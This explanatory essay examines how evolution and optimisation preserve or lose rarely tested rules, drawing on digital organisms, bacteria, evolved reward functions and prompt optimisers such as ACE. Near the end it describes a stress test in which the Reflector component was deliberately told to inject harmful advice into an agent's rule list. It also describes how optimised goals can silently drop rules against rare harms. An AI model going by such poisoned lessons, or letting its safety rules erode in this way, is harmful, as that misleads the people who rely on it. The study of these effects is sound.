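*Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* extends the work to biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins designed to illustrate evolution, and finds the same bias towards simplicity. Johnston and colleagues expect the effect to be weaker for traits that depend on many genes. Their argument is about which new forms mutation supplies, so it matters less when a population already has plenty of variation for selection to act on.

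### Neural networks before and after training

A neural network's parameters correspond to the genotype, and the function it computes corresponds to the phenotype. Many parameter settings can compute the same function, so random settings may produce some functions more often than others.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias for functions of seven true-or-false inputs. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers drew 100 million random parameter settings for a network with ten layers of 40 units. With the usual size of starting weights, each extra bit of description length roughly halved a function's probability but roughly doubled the number of functions, so the network was about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. A function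 picked at random from all the possible ones would almost always be highly complex.

Larger starting weights weakened the bias. At eight times the usual spread, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that the network nearly always computed one of them. The preprint, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), also includes a proof that the bias disappears in an extreme version of this regime.

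Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations until they made no errors, and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training data perfectly. In 1,000 runs for each of three target functions, networks with the usual starting weights most often learned a function simpler than the target. Networks with the larger starting weights typically learned a function more complex than the target, and they made more errors on new cases than the usual networks did when the target was simple. When the target was very complex, both kinds of network did poorly.

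The training method was the same for both, so the difference came from the networks' starting bias. This agrees with *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), which compared ordinary training with drawing parameters at random and keeping only those that fit the data. The two methods had similar probabilities of finding a given function, which suggests that training is not the main source of the bias.

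An exception that the training data never test is therefore unlikely in a network, much as it is in an evolved program. Suppose a plain rule takes 20 bits to describe, the rule with its exception takes 35, and each extra bit halves the probability. If both fit the training data, the plain rule is 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times as likely. One training example of the exception rules out the plain rule if training continues until there are no errors.

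The network may still learn an exception that the data do not require, because there are also about 33,000 times as many 35-bit functions as 20-bit ones. But that exception is unlikely to be the one the designers intended. The simpler rule may also be wrong. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* warns that simple solutions to hard problems often depend on superficial features that hold only in the training data.

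These measurements come from small networks, and their relevance to large AI systems is uncertain. In networks trained to recognise images, Mingard and colleagues found that larger starting weights again led to more errors on new data, but could not calculate the full probabilities. They expect that in systems such as GPT-4, the training process adds important biases of its own.

### What counts as simple

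No general method can calculate the true description length of an output, so researchers use substitutes. Dingle and colleagues and Mingard and colleagues mostly measured how much a compression program could shorten a list of outputs. Johnston and colleagues counted the different kinds of connection needed to assemble a shape. Several of these teams got similar results with other measures, so the general pattern does not depend on one measure. But a compression program can miss regularity. It cannot shorten the digits of π, for example, although a short program can generate them.

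A rule's simplicity also depends on which instructions are available. In theory, switching from one general programming language to another changes description lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be large compared with the length of a short rule. The exception in the table takes four instructions with AND, OR, NAND and NOR. If the machine also had XOR, which returns true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, the rule would be A XOR (B AND C) and take only two instructions.

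The hospital's recall clause could be simple for a system that already distinguishes recalled drugs from others, but complex for one that has to identify the recalled ones from batch numbers. The clause's length in the written instructions does not indicate which is the case.

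## The loss of functions that selection seldom tests

Selection can preserve a function it seldom tests only if it removes broken copies at least as fast as mutation creates them. Biologists have worked out how strong selection must be to do this, and have watched unused functions decay in bacteria and self-copying computer programs.

### The error threshold

Manfred Eigen derived the limit in 1971, while studying how the first self-copying molecules could have kept their information. Suppose a part works only if all L of its sites are correct, and each site has a chance u of being miscopied. A new copy is then intact with probability (1 − u)^L. Let s be the reproduction rate of organisms with a working part, divided by the rate of those with a broken one. For every child of an organism with a broken part, an organism with a working part has s children, and s × (1 − u)^L of them inherit it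 intact. The working part persists only if:

s × (1 − u)^L > 1

When u is small, this is approximately:

L < ln(s) / u

This limit is the error threshold. With one error per thousand sites, the requirements are:

| Essential sites (L) | Copies intact | Advantage needed (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 1.01 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 2.72 |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 149 |

The formula assumes that any error breaks the part and that later errors never repair it. Errors elsewhere in the genome cancel out because they affect both kinds of organism equally.

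With the point values from the discussion of size penalties, the hospital's drug program earns 3.6 points for reordering low stock, and the exception for quarantining recalled stock raises the total to 3.8. Under fitness-proportional selection, the exception gives an advantage (s) of 1.056, which can maintain up to 54 nodes at an error rate (u) of 0.001 per node. The clause has only ten nodes (L), so it survives. In the long run, the share of programs with a working copy is (s × (1 − u)^L − 1) / (s − 1), or about 81 per cent.

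The clause that releases recalled stock on a doctor's signature raises the total from 3.8 to 3.82, a factor of about 1.005. That advantage can maintain only five nodes, so the ten-node clause decays even though it is useful and size is not penalized. Cutting the error rate to 0.0001 would raise the limit to 52 nodes and preserve the clause.

If the tests never trigger a clause, s is 1 and the limit is zero. After about 69 generations, half the population would have damage in a group of ten untested nodes.

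Small populations lose weakly useful parts even when copying is accurate. According to the nearly neutral theory, which Tomoko Ohta proposed in 1973, selection reliably removes a harmful mutation only if its disadvantage exceeds roughly one divided by the effective population size. In a population of 100, the threshold is 1 per cent, twice the advantage the doctor's exception provides.

If recalls occur only once every T generations, damage accumulates between them, and the limit becomes ln(s) / (u × T). An advantage of 2.7 that could maintain 1,000 sites if it applied every generation can maintain only about ten if it applies once every 100 generations.

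Making the rare test harsher raises the limit only slowly, because the limit depends on the logarithm of s. Suppose the test kills every program without a working clause. In a population of 1,000, with 100 generations between tests, a clause longer than about 69 sites would on average have less than one intact copy when the test came.

### Damage or selection for loss

*The Origins of Specialization* (Cooper, 2014) describes two ways bacteria can lose an unused function. Mutations can break the function without affecting fitness, which is called mutation accumulation. Selection can also favour mutations that break it because they improve something the organism does use, which is called antagonistic pleiotropy. This includes cases where the unused function only wasted energy, much as an untested clause lowers fitness under a size penalty. A mutation that breaks the function without affecting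 fitness can also spread by hitchhiking, when it is in the same genome as a beneficial mutation.

Slowing the rate of random change would protect a clause of an intricate goal from accumulated damage, but not from selection that favors losing the clause.

Ostrowski (2005), in *Adaptation and Specialization in Biological and Digital Organisms*, separated the two causes using Avida, a software world of small programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. She published the study with Charles Ofria and Richard Lenski in 2007. In Avida, programs that perform a rewarded logic function receive extra processor time, which lets them copy themselves faster. Ostrowski first evolved ten generalist ancestors by rewarding nine functions. She then started ten populations from each ancestor and rewarded only EQU, which compares two binary numbers and marks the positions where they match. Each population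 held 3,600 programs, with an average of one mutation per ten copies.

Because Avida records every line of descent, Ostrowski could find the mutation that destroyed each function and measure its effect on fitness. Of 470 such mutations, 303 were neutral or harmful and 167 were beneficial, so accumulated damage was the more common cause of loss. But beneficial mutations made up 36 per cent of those that destroyed a function and 24 per cent of the rest, so selection for loss also contributed. The excess was statistically significant for seven of the ten ancestors.

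A smaller share of the losses was beneficial when the mutation rate was higher. Ostrowski adjusted the length of the runs so that populations at each rate underwent about the same number of mutations. The average population had 1.92 beneficial and 2.76 non-beneficial losses at 0.01 mutations per copy, compared with 1.38 and 3.20 at 0.3.

### Functions that survive by sharing code

Only seven of Ostrowski's 100 populations lost every unrewarded function. All ten populations descended from one ancestor kept OR, and all ten from another kept both AND and OR, although neither function was rewarded.

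To find out why, Ostrowski disabled the ancestors' instructions one at a time and recorded which functions stopped working. In the first of these ancestors, every instruction that OR needed was also essential to EQU, so a mutation that broke one of them would also destroy EQU, the function that earned the reward. Across all the ancestors, functions with no instructions of their own were the most likely to survive, and the chance of survival fell quickly as the number of unshared instructions rose.

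Ostrowski took the ancestor whose descendants had kept the most functions and ran ten more populations from it without rewarding any function, even EQU. These populations lost every function, so a shortage of mutations could not explain why some functions had survived earlier.

When a rarely tested function shares code with one that is tested often, selection protects only the shared code. If the hospital's recall clause uses the same stock check as the reordering rule, selection will maintain the stock check. But only the recall clause uses the test for whether a drug has been recalled, so that test can still decay.

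### Twelve populations of bacteria on glucose

The best-known evidence from living organisms comes from Lenski's long-term experiment, which has kept 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* on glucose since 1988. In 2000, Cooper and Lenski reported that after 20,000 generations the bacteria had become worse at using many other foods, as measured by a dye test for respiration. Several patterns suggested that selection had favored these losses. The declines came early, when the bacteria were improving fastest on glucose, and affected the same foods in many populations. Some populations had become mutators, with mutation rates about 100 times higher than normal, but they had not lost significantly more than the others.

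Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, reached the opposite conclusion. When they repeated the respiration test, it showed a decline even on glucose, on which the bacteria had clearly improved. They therefore measured growth rates directly, and compared each evolved strain with its ancestors on each food:

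| Generation | Strains | Faster growth | Slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Normal mutation rate | 118 | 58 |
| 20,000 | Mutators | 47 | 41 |
| 50,000 | Normal mutation rate | 80 | 52 |
| 50,000 | Mutators | 39 | 115 |

Even after 50,000 generations, populations with normal mutation rates had more gains than losses in growth on alternative foods. By then, five of the seven populations with high mutation rates (mutators) grew more slowly, or not at all, on nearly every alternative food. Accumulated damage explains this better than selection, because selection should have produced these losses before so many mutations built up. But selection does appear to have caused some losses, such as the loss of the ability to use ribose, which happened early in every population.

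Many of the abilities that seemed lost were only damaged. Mutations often make proteins less stable, and unstable proteins work better at lower temperatures. When Leiby and Marx lowered the temperature from 37°C to 30°C, the mutators regained growth in 35 of the 61 cases where they had lost it, compared with 6 of 23 for the other strains.

Leiby and Marx found no significant relationship between the number of genes specific to a function and the loss of growth. This went against the prediction that a function with more genes of its own would decay faster because mutations could damage it in more places. Leiby and Marx suggest that mutations in regulatory genes, which their model of metabolism left out, may be partly responsible.

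Leiby and Marx also point out that only tests of individual mutations can establish the cause of a loss. In *Antagonistic pleiotropy for carbon use is rare in new mutations*, Sane, Miranda and Agashe (2018) tested 80 single mutations that had arisen in *E. coli* under weak selection. About 46 per cent affected the use of more than one food, but only 11 per cent helped with one and hurt with another. Among beneficial mutations, about 4 per cent did. These results make widespread trade-offs less likely, although the mutations tested were not the ones that spread in Lenski's populations.

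Other unused abilities declined more consistently. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reports tests of 15 antibiotics on *E. coli* from the same experiment, which had evolved without exposure to antibiotics for up to 50,000 generations. Resistance decreased ten times as often as it increased.

A function can also decay while it is still used occasionally. *Asymmetric Evolvability Leads to Specialization without Trade-Offs* simulated populations that encountered a common environment and a rarer but otherwise equivalent one. Adapting to the common environment interfered with adapting to the rare one, and eventually trapped populations as specialists, even when specialising was a disadvantage. The effect was much stronger when genomes rarely recombined. One likely reason is that, without recombination, a mutation that helps in the common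 environment spreads together with any damage to rarely used functions in the same genome.

### Survival of the flattest

High mutation rates also change which organisms win. Claus Wilke and his colleagues evolved two populations of digital organisms from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the pairs, the main program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the main program from the high-mutation population. When the team made the two programs in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates, the slower one won at higher rates in all 12.

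The slower programs won because mutations did them less harm. Caltech explains the result with a landscape in which height represents the rate of copying. Many offspring of a fast program on a narrow peak land far below it, while most offspring of a slower program on a broad, flat peak copy almost as fast as their parent. The researchers called this "survival of the flattest".

The same arithmetic applies to an exception that makes a program better but easier to break. The earlier ten-node exception, which raised fitness from 9 to 10, was a disadvantage when each node's chance of mutating, u, was 2 per cent. It becomes an advantage when u falls below about 1.05 per cent, because 10 × (1 − u)^10 then exceeds 9.

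Organisms can become robust without giving anything up. In *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, Edlund and Adami found that as programs adapted to a high mutation rate, the average mutation did less harm, until in many cases up to 30 per cent of mutations were neutral. The effects of different mutations also became more independent of one another, which Edlund and Adami interpret as breaking the links between vital sections of code. In the Avida experiments of *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms*, however, this robustness tended to hinder further adaptation in the short term, at least in a simple environment.

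Evolution can also reduce the error rate itself. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, mentions an experiment in which organisms could evolve their own mutation rate. The experimenters expected this to improve the results, but the rate evolved to zero.

### Why idle DNA can be dangerous

The same collection reports that Carole Knibbe, then a doctoral student, complained that her simulations in Aevol, a model of evolving genomes, had produced only one clear result, which was that genomes were smaller when mutation rates were higher. Coding DNA was expected to shrink, since the error threshold is inversely proportional to the error rate, and real microbes follow a similar pattern known as Drake's rule. But the non-coding DNA shrank too, which no model had predicted.

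The explanation is that Aevol's mutations can duplicate or delete long stretches of a genome, as well as change single sites. If every site has its own chance of becoming a breakpoint, idle DNA adds breakpoints, and a deletion that starts in idle DNA can also remove working genes. Later mathematical work showed that selection for robustness to such large changes strongly limits genome size. Idle DNA therefore has the opposite effect from padding in GP, which protects against crossover.

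The genomes of simulated cells in *From genotypes to organisms* (2020) grew dramatically early in evolution, with no immediate gain in fitness, and then shrank sharply. The cells' genes coded for enzymes, pumps and regulators, and their mutations included duplications and deletions.

### Complexity that cannot easily be undone

Complexity can also last because removing it has become harmful, even though adding it never helped. Suppose the hospital's program acquires a routine that standardises the spelling of drug names before the stock check runs. The stock check already handles every spelling, so the routine is useless. A later mutation leaves the check unable to handle variant spellings. This does no harm, because the names now arrive in standard form. The program now needs both parts to do what one part did before, and selection will maintain both.

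Biologists call this process constructive neutral evolution. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* compares it to a ratchet that works by probability. Undoing the dependency requires reversing one particular mutation, but new dependencies can arise in many other places. Living systems also generally tolerate gaining a component better than losing one. Complexity therefore tends to rise even if no step improves fitness.

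Complexity can persist even when simpler designs would be better. *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* cites models in which neutral complexity persists through sign epistasis, where whether a mutation helps or harms depends on which other mutations are present. In these models, complexity can evolve even though it makes organisms more vulnerable to mutation. This disadvantage is often offset because later innovations can build on the extra parts. The networks evolved in the paper also differed significantly in complexity after reaching perfect scores on the same task.

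In both the ratchet and Ostrowski's shared code, unrewarded structure persists because something that selection tests depends on it. A recall clause that never runs lacks this protection because it produces no output for other parts to depend on.

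## Experiments in which the goal itself evolves

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the goal and only the programs evolved. In other experiments, the goal evolves too. Researchers have encoded it as an inherited neural network, as a reward function, and as written instructions that a language model revises. Each encoding is separate from the behaviour it produces, so researchers can check whether the goal grows, shrinks or decays.

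### Agents that inherit a goal

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman described simulated agents that lived on a grid among food, predators and hiding places. Each agent had two neural networks, both of which took in what the agent could see and how much energy it had. The evaluation network returned a single number for how good the situation was, and the action network output one of four moves.

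As Mitchell explains in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, the agents learned by comparing each situation's score with the one before. The learning algorithm made a move more likely if the score rose and less likely if it fell. Learning changed only the action network, so the evaluation network stayed the same for life and served as an inborn goal. Offspring inherited the weights their parents were born with, apart from occasional mutations, so nothing a parent had learned passed to them directly.

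In Ackley and Littman's experiment, agents died if they ran out of energy or met a predator, and they could reproduce once they had stored enough energy. There was no explicit fitness function. The two networks had 84 weights in total, each encoded in four bits of a 336-bit genome. Because every genome had the same length, the goal could not bloat or shrink, and selection could only conserve it or let it drift.

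Ackley and Littman tested whether inherited goals helped by running 100 populations of each of five kinds for up to a million time steps and recording when each died out. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest, and those that learned without evolving lasted almost as long. Populations that evolved without learning lasted only slightly longer than those with fixed random weights, and 60 per cent of them were extinct by about step 1,500. Populations whose agents ignored their surroundings and moved at random outlasted both of these kinds.

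Ackley and Littman suggested that chance produces a good evaluation network more easily than a good action network. Random weights often supplied a usable goal, and the agents then learned behaviour to match it. Such a goal, for example "being near food is good", is probably one of the simple functions that are common among random networks, which limits what the experiment can show about intricate goals.

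### When goal genes drift

Ackley and Littman then extended one long-lived run and measured how fast different genes changed. Mutation affected all parts of the genome equally, so if a gene changed slowly, selection must have been removing the changes. For comparison, the genomes included genes that coded for nothing.

Over the whole run, the non-coding genes changed fastest, the genes for evaluating food changed more slowly, and the genes for acting on food changed most slowly. During the first 600,000 time steps, however, the evaluation genes changed least.

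Ackley and Littman interpreted this as a case of the Baldwin effect, in which learning helps a trait become inborn. At first, agents had to learn to approach food, which they could do only if they had inherited a goal that scored being near food as good. Because these agents survived, evolution had time to build this behavior into the action network's starting weights. Once agents approached food from birth, they needed the goal less.

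A simple calculation shows how far the pressure on a goal can fall. Suppose that the number of offspring depends on how much food an agent approaches, and that a useful goal teaches an agent to approach all food by the middle of its life. An agent with a blank goal, which gives every situation the same score, learns nothing and keeps its inborn behaviour. The last column applies the error threshold, ln(s)/u, with one error per thousand sites:

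| Food approached from birth | Lifetime average with a useful goal | Lifetime average with a blank goal | Advantage of the useful goal (s) | Sites that selection can maintain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 3.0 | About 1,100 |
| 95% | 97.5% | 95% | 1.026 | About 26 |

The goal is equally accurate in both rows, but selection can maintain far less of it in the second row because the behaviour no longer depends on the goal.

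Selection would still act against a harmful goal. An agent that approached 95 per cent of food from birth, but whose goal scored food as bad, would learn to avoid food and might halve its lifetime intake. A population could therefore lose the details of a goal while selection continued to remove harmful goals. This may be one reason why the evaluation genes changed more slowly than the non-coding ones over the whole run.

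Good behaviour is therefore poor evidence that the goal behind it is intact. A drifted goal would show in behaviour if the world changed. For example, if a new kind of food appeared, agents would again have to learn to approach it, using an evaluation network that had drifted.

These change rates come from one run and concern one simple goal. Mitchell and Forrest (1993) cautioned in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* that nobody had completely analysed the effect or determined its strength.

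An earlier experiment by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan shows the same division of labour between evolution and learning, but it evolved a solution rather than a goal. Each of their networks had 20 possible connections. A gene could fix a connection as present or absent, or leave it for the network to guess. Only one of the roughly one million combinations worked, and each network had 1,000 guesses to find it.

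With guessing allowed, evolution found networks with all 20 connections correctly fixed, which it never did otherwise. But it did not fix every connection throughout the population. In a replication by Richard Belew, about 30 per cent of the genes still left their connection open after 500 generations. That is about six connections per network, which take an average of 64 of the 1,000 available guesses to set correctly. Hinton and Nowlan argued that needing so few guesses puts little pressure on evolution to fix the rest. Another possible reason is that their simulation had no mutation, so a population that lost the correct gene for a connection could never get it back.

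### Why the best reward differs from fitness

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The designer usually writes the reward function to match the task. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, asked which reward function evolution would choose. They separated the fitness function, which scores an agent's whole life, from the reward function, which gives the agent something to learn from at every step. The optimal reward function is:

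r* = argmax E[F(h)]

An agent learns from a candidate reward r in a world drawn at random from those it might face. The fitness function F then scores h, the history of the agent's lifetime. E is the average score over many worlds and lifetimes, and "argmax" selects the candidate with the highest average.

Fitness itself can be one of the candidate rewards. An agent that could immediately work out the fittest behaviour would need no other reward. But an agent that learns slowly, or dies young, may do better with a reward for something that leads to fitness. The best reward therefore depends on how the agent learns and the worlds it encounters, as well as the fitness function.

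Singh and colleagues use curiosity as an example from animals, concluding that evolution made exploration rewarding in itself because it contributed to reproductive success. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and will cross electrified grids to do so. Animals probably don't value exploration just because they have learned that it leads to food, since children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned the connection. A learned reward also fades unless food or another basic reward keeps following it, while exploration stays rewarding even when none follows.

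Fitness in this framework is a single score, but the best reward may combine food, water, novelty and anything else that helps a particular learner. An evolved goal can therefore have more parts than the score used to select it. Singh and colleagues place these rewards on a continuum, from those closely connected with evolutionary success to those only distantly connected with it.

This elaboration differs from bloat because the extra parts raise fitness, but it does not make the goal match the specification more closely. For example, the hospital's system might evolve a reward for checking batch numbers because checking helps it learn to find recalled drugs. It could then keep checking batch numbers even when no one benefits.

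Reward designers can avoid that problem with shaping, which adds hints to a reward without changing which behaviour is best, so an agent that learns for long enough ends up behaving as it would without the hints. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately dropped this guarantee and searched for rewards that define a new, easier problem with a closely related solution.

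### Reward functions written as programs

Niekum evolved rewards in Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world that Singh, Lewis and Andrew Barto had devised. Food is in one corner and water in another, and neither moves during an agent's lifetime. The agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. Drinking removes its thirst for one step, and at every later step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again. Eating removes its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds a point to its fitness.

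Drinking earns no fitness points, so an agent whose reward equals fitness gets no immediate sign that drinking is useful. If water and food are in adjacent corners of the six-by-six grid, they are at least five moves apart, and an agent that drinks and walks straight to the food has roughly a 60 per cent chance of arriving without thirst. The chance falls below 40 per cent if they are in opposite corners, at least ten moves apart. A reward that also depends on thirst can reinforce drinking immediately.

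Singh, Lewis and Barto had earlier tested every reward function in a small set and found some that worked better than using fitness itself as the reward. Those functions could respond to only a few variables and take only certain values. Niekum replaced the exhaustive search with PushGP, a GP system that evolves programs in a language able to express any computable function. Each program took in facts about the agent's situation and returned a reward. The program's fitness was how well agents performed when they learned from that reward, across worlds with food and water in different places.

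With only hunger and thirst as inputs, the evolved reward produced fitter agents than the best reward from the exhaustive search, because PushGP could fine-tune the reward's values. When Niekum added the agent's horizontal and vertical position, the search progressed more slowly until about the tenth generation, then found a slightly better reward. Position probably helped partly because food and water are always in corners, so a reward can draw an agent towards corners before the agent knows which ones to visit.

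Niekum also added two or four irrelevant inputs, each a random whole number from 0 to 4. This slowed progress relatively little, and Niekum concluded that the search had quickly learned to ignore them.

That conclusion rests on fitness, which does not show what the programs contained. A program can ignore a random number by leaving it out or by using it only in code that has no effect, such as `noise - noise`, and the agent receives the same reward either way. The experiment shows that selection can add useful terms to a goal and prevent useless inputs from affecting it. It does not show whether the goals bloated, because the paper does not include the evolved programs, give their lengths or describe a step to simplify them.

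Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) suggested in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* that evolved rewards might be especially useful when agents face many different worlds, when the world changes, or when agents have short lives. In notes on the paper, Langdon describes the gain in an unchanging world as statistically significant but apparently slight. The gain was larger in changing worlds and for short-lived agents.

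This fits the pattern in Ackley and Littman's run. An inherited goal helps most when agents have much to learn and little time to learn it. When the world is stable and agents live long, those with a plain reward eventually learn nearly the same behaviour as those with a detailed one, so selection for the detail is weaker.

### Rewards that keep changing

The definition of an optimal reward assumes that the environments an agent might face do not evolve. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this assumption fails when agents evolve together. Each agent is part of the others' environment, so a change in one agent's behaviour can change which reward is best for another. A reward for approaching strangers may be useful while strangers share food and harmful once they start to steal it. Evolution therefore keeps adjusting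 the reward with no clear end point.

Abrantes and colleagues avoided the problem by using a fixed reward instead of an evolved one. In their simulation, the reward reflects how well an agent's genes survive and reproduce, including the copies carried by its relatives. They argue that this reward always stays aligned with fitness, although it may not be the best one for learning. The method works only in a simulation because something outside the agent has to identify its relatives and calculate the reward.

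In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) let the rewards change in a simulated ecosystem of plants and mobile creatures called Ents. Ents have to find food, avoid injury and reproduce, and they can collect objects such as coins and give them to one another. An Ent's reward has several components, each weighted by a coefficient.

An Ent inherits these coefficients from its mother, along with an expectation of how much reward each component will bring over time. When it becomes a parent, it passes on versions revised by its own experience. Unlike Ackley and Littman's agents, Ents can therefore pass on something they have learned about what to value. Selection also plays a part, because Ents with harmful rewards are less likely to survive and have offspring. This selection happens only through survival, without anyone scoring the Ents against a target.

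Bailey found that populations abandoned a behaviour their rewards had originally encouraged after it became harmful. The populations also strengthened a beneficial behaviour and responded appropriately to new items in their environment. An inherited goal can therefore lose a component because that component is harmful, and not only because selection no longer maintains it.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether goals become more intricate, because Bailey's method only adjusts the rewards for existing behaviours. It can make a component more or less important, but it does not create new exceptions or add conditions to old ones. Bailey notes that a complete approach would also have to discover new actions and reward them.

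### Instructions that lose their detail

Developers can also change a language model's behaviour by revising its written instructions, without altering its weights. An automatic optimiser runs the model on tasks, then uses a language model to read the results and propose changes to the instructions. The instructions have no fixed length, so they can grow or shrink.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe two ways revised instructions lose detail. They call the first "brevity bias", a tendency for optimisation to settle on short, generic prompts. They cite work by Gao and colleagues on prompts for writing software tests, in which optimisers repeatedly arrived at nearly the same instruction, "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". The optimised prompts also tended to inherit faults from the starting prompts.

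Brevity bias resembles parsimony pressure, but it has no explicit coefficient that a user could lower. Some optimisers treat brevity as an advantage, including GEPA (2025), which keeps a set of strong prompts and uses a language model to improve them after examining the model's attempts at a task.

The second way is "context collapse", which can happen when a language model rewrites the whole text at every step. Zhang and colleagues observed it in Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model maintains a collection of strategies and code snippets for future tasks. They tested the method on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated applications such as email. Length is in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

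| Stage | Length of the collection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before any adaptation | None | 63.7% |
| Step 60 | 18,282 tokens | 66.7% |
| Step 61 | 122 tokens | 57.1% |

A single rewrite removed more than 99 per cent of the text. If it had removed only useful advice, accuracy should have returned to about 63.7 per cent. Accuracy was lower than that, which suggests that the remaining summary was misleading, although this is one case study and part of the difference may be chance.

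This collapse happened in one step, unlike the gradual decay of a seldom-tested function. It resembles a hoist mutation, in which a small piece of a program replaces the whole. In GP, selection would probably discard such a damaged child while other programs survived. But Dynamic Cheatsheet carries only one collection forward, so it lost the old version.

Whether the text grows or shrinks also depends on what the model is editing. Language models tend to lengthen ordinary programs under repeated prompting, but here repeated rewriting produced a much shorter text. Both changes may come from how the model edits rather than from any selective advantage of the result.

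### Keeping rules as separate items

To prevent collapse, Zhang and colleagues built a system called ACE, which stores its instructions as a list of separate items. An item might contain a strategy, a fact about the subject or a warning about a common mistake. Each item also has an ID number and counts of how often the model has found it helpful or harmful.

ACE divides the work among three roles, and in the main experiments the same language model plays all three. The Generator attempts a task and notes which items helped or misled it. The Reflector extracts lessons from the attempt. The Curator turns those lessons into new or revised items, and ordinary software merges them into the list. The language model therefore never rewrites the whole text, and items unrelated to the current task stay unchanged.

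On AppWorld, the unmodified agent averaged 42.4 per cent across four measures of task completion. GEPA raised the average to 46.4 per cent and ACE to 59.4 per cent. GEPA and ACE differ in several ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of keeping items separate. Zhang and colleagues tested that by removing only the incremental updates from ACE:

| System | Average score on AppWorld's normal tasks |
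|---|---|
| Unmodified agent | 53.3% |
| ACE without incremental updates | 56.9% |
| ACE with incremental updates | 70.3% |

Without incremental updates, ACE kept only 3.6 points of its 17-point gain. The same language model proposed the lessons in both versions, so most of the gain depended on how the system stored them. This is the paper's strongest evidence that a revision method can destroy useful detail even when the task rewards that detail.

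Zhang and colleagues also measured how much text the agents had to read, using a lighter version of ACE with fewer rounds of revision. For each task, the ACE agent read an average of 366,395 tokens, the GEPA agent 168,504 and the unmodified agent 171,628. An agent rereads its instructions at every step, along with a growing record of its work, so these totals don't measure prompt length directly. But they suggest that GEPA improved the agent's instructions without making them much longer, while ACE added a lot of text.

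Scores rose as ACE's lists grew, so the growth was not all bloat. But on FiNER, a test of labelling terms in financial documents, raising the limit on length from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens did not improve accuracy, which was 78.6 per cent at the lower limit and 78.3 per cent at the higher one.

These measurements are in tokens. Zhang and colleagues did not count how many distinct rules the lists contained or how many conditions each rule had. A list can grow by adding new exceptions or by repeating old advice, and ACE has a separate step for finding and merging items with similar meanings.

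Longer lists are also not always better. Zhang and colleagues note that some tasks need only a short instruction or a single reusable rule. On a test of writing database queries, ACE scored slightly higher on average than GEPA, but GEPA scored higher on the moderate and challenging questions.

The cost of extra length also depends on the technology. Providers can store the unchanging part of a prompt and charge less for reusing it. When Zhang and colleagues measured this with one provider, stored text made up 91.8 per cent of ACE's input, which cut the input's cost by 82.6 per cent. This amounts to weaker parsimony pressure, because the price of an extra token fell to about a sixth and a rule could justify its length with a much smaller benefit.

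### Rules that seldom apply

If the hospital kept its drug rules in a text that an optimiser revised, a check before each revision would prevent the most obvious losses. GEPA includes such a check. In Zhang and colleagues' AppWorld comparison, it tested candidate prompts on 57 tasks, and these tests accounted for 68 per cent of GEPA's input tokens during prompt improvement.

A check of 57 randomly drawn cases protects only rules that apply fairly often. In the earlier example, 5 per cent of cases involved quarantining recalled stock, so there is a 5 per cent chance that none of the 57 involves this rule. The exception for releasing stock on a doctor's signature applied in 0.5 per cent of cases, so there is a 75 per cent chance that none involves it. If none does, a revision that dropped the exception would score as well as one that kept it.

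Separate items protect such a rule better, because ACE can leave it untouched for as long as it is irrelevant. But the step that merges similar items might still remove the rule by combining, for example, "quarantine recalled stock" with "release recalled stock if a doctor signs", since their wording is similar. ACE also removes older or less useful items when the list reaches its length limit, and these could include a rule that has had no chance to be useful because it has never applied.

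The stable accuracy on FiNER does not rule out such losses, because accuracy is an average over all cases and would hardly change if the list lost a rule that applied to one case in 200. Zhang and colleagues measured task performance but did not test whether particular rare rules stayed in the list.

A list that preserves detail also preserves mistakes. On FiNER, accuracy rose from 70.7 to 78.3 per cent when ACE received the correct answers for its training cases, but fell to 67.3 per cent when it revised its list during the test without being told the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute such declines to misleading lessons that enter the list when feedback is unreliable.

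Occasional bad lessons did less damage. In another test, the researchers instructed the Reflector to give harmful advice at regular intervals. Accuracy was still 76.1 per cent when the Reflector did this at every fifth step, and fell below the unmodified model's 70.7 per cent only when it did so at every step.

Most of the text in these experiments was advice on how to complete tasks, and the tasks stayed fixed. The results therefore apply most directly to how a system pursues a goal. They would apply to the goal itself if developers let an optimiser rewrite the rules for what a system should value or avoid. Such rules may be harder to preserve, because a rule against a rare kind of harm may never raise the score on ordinary tasks.

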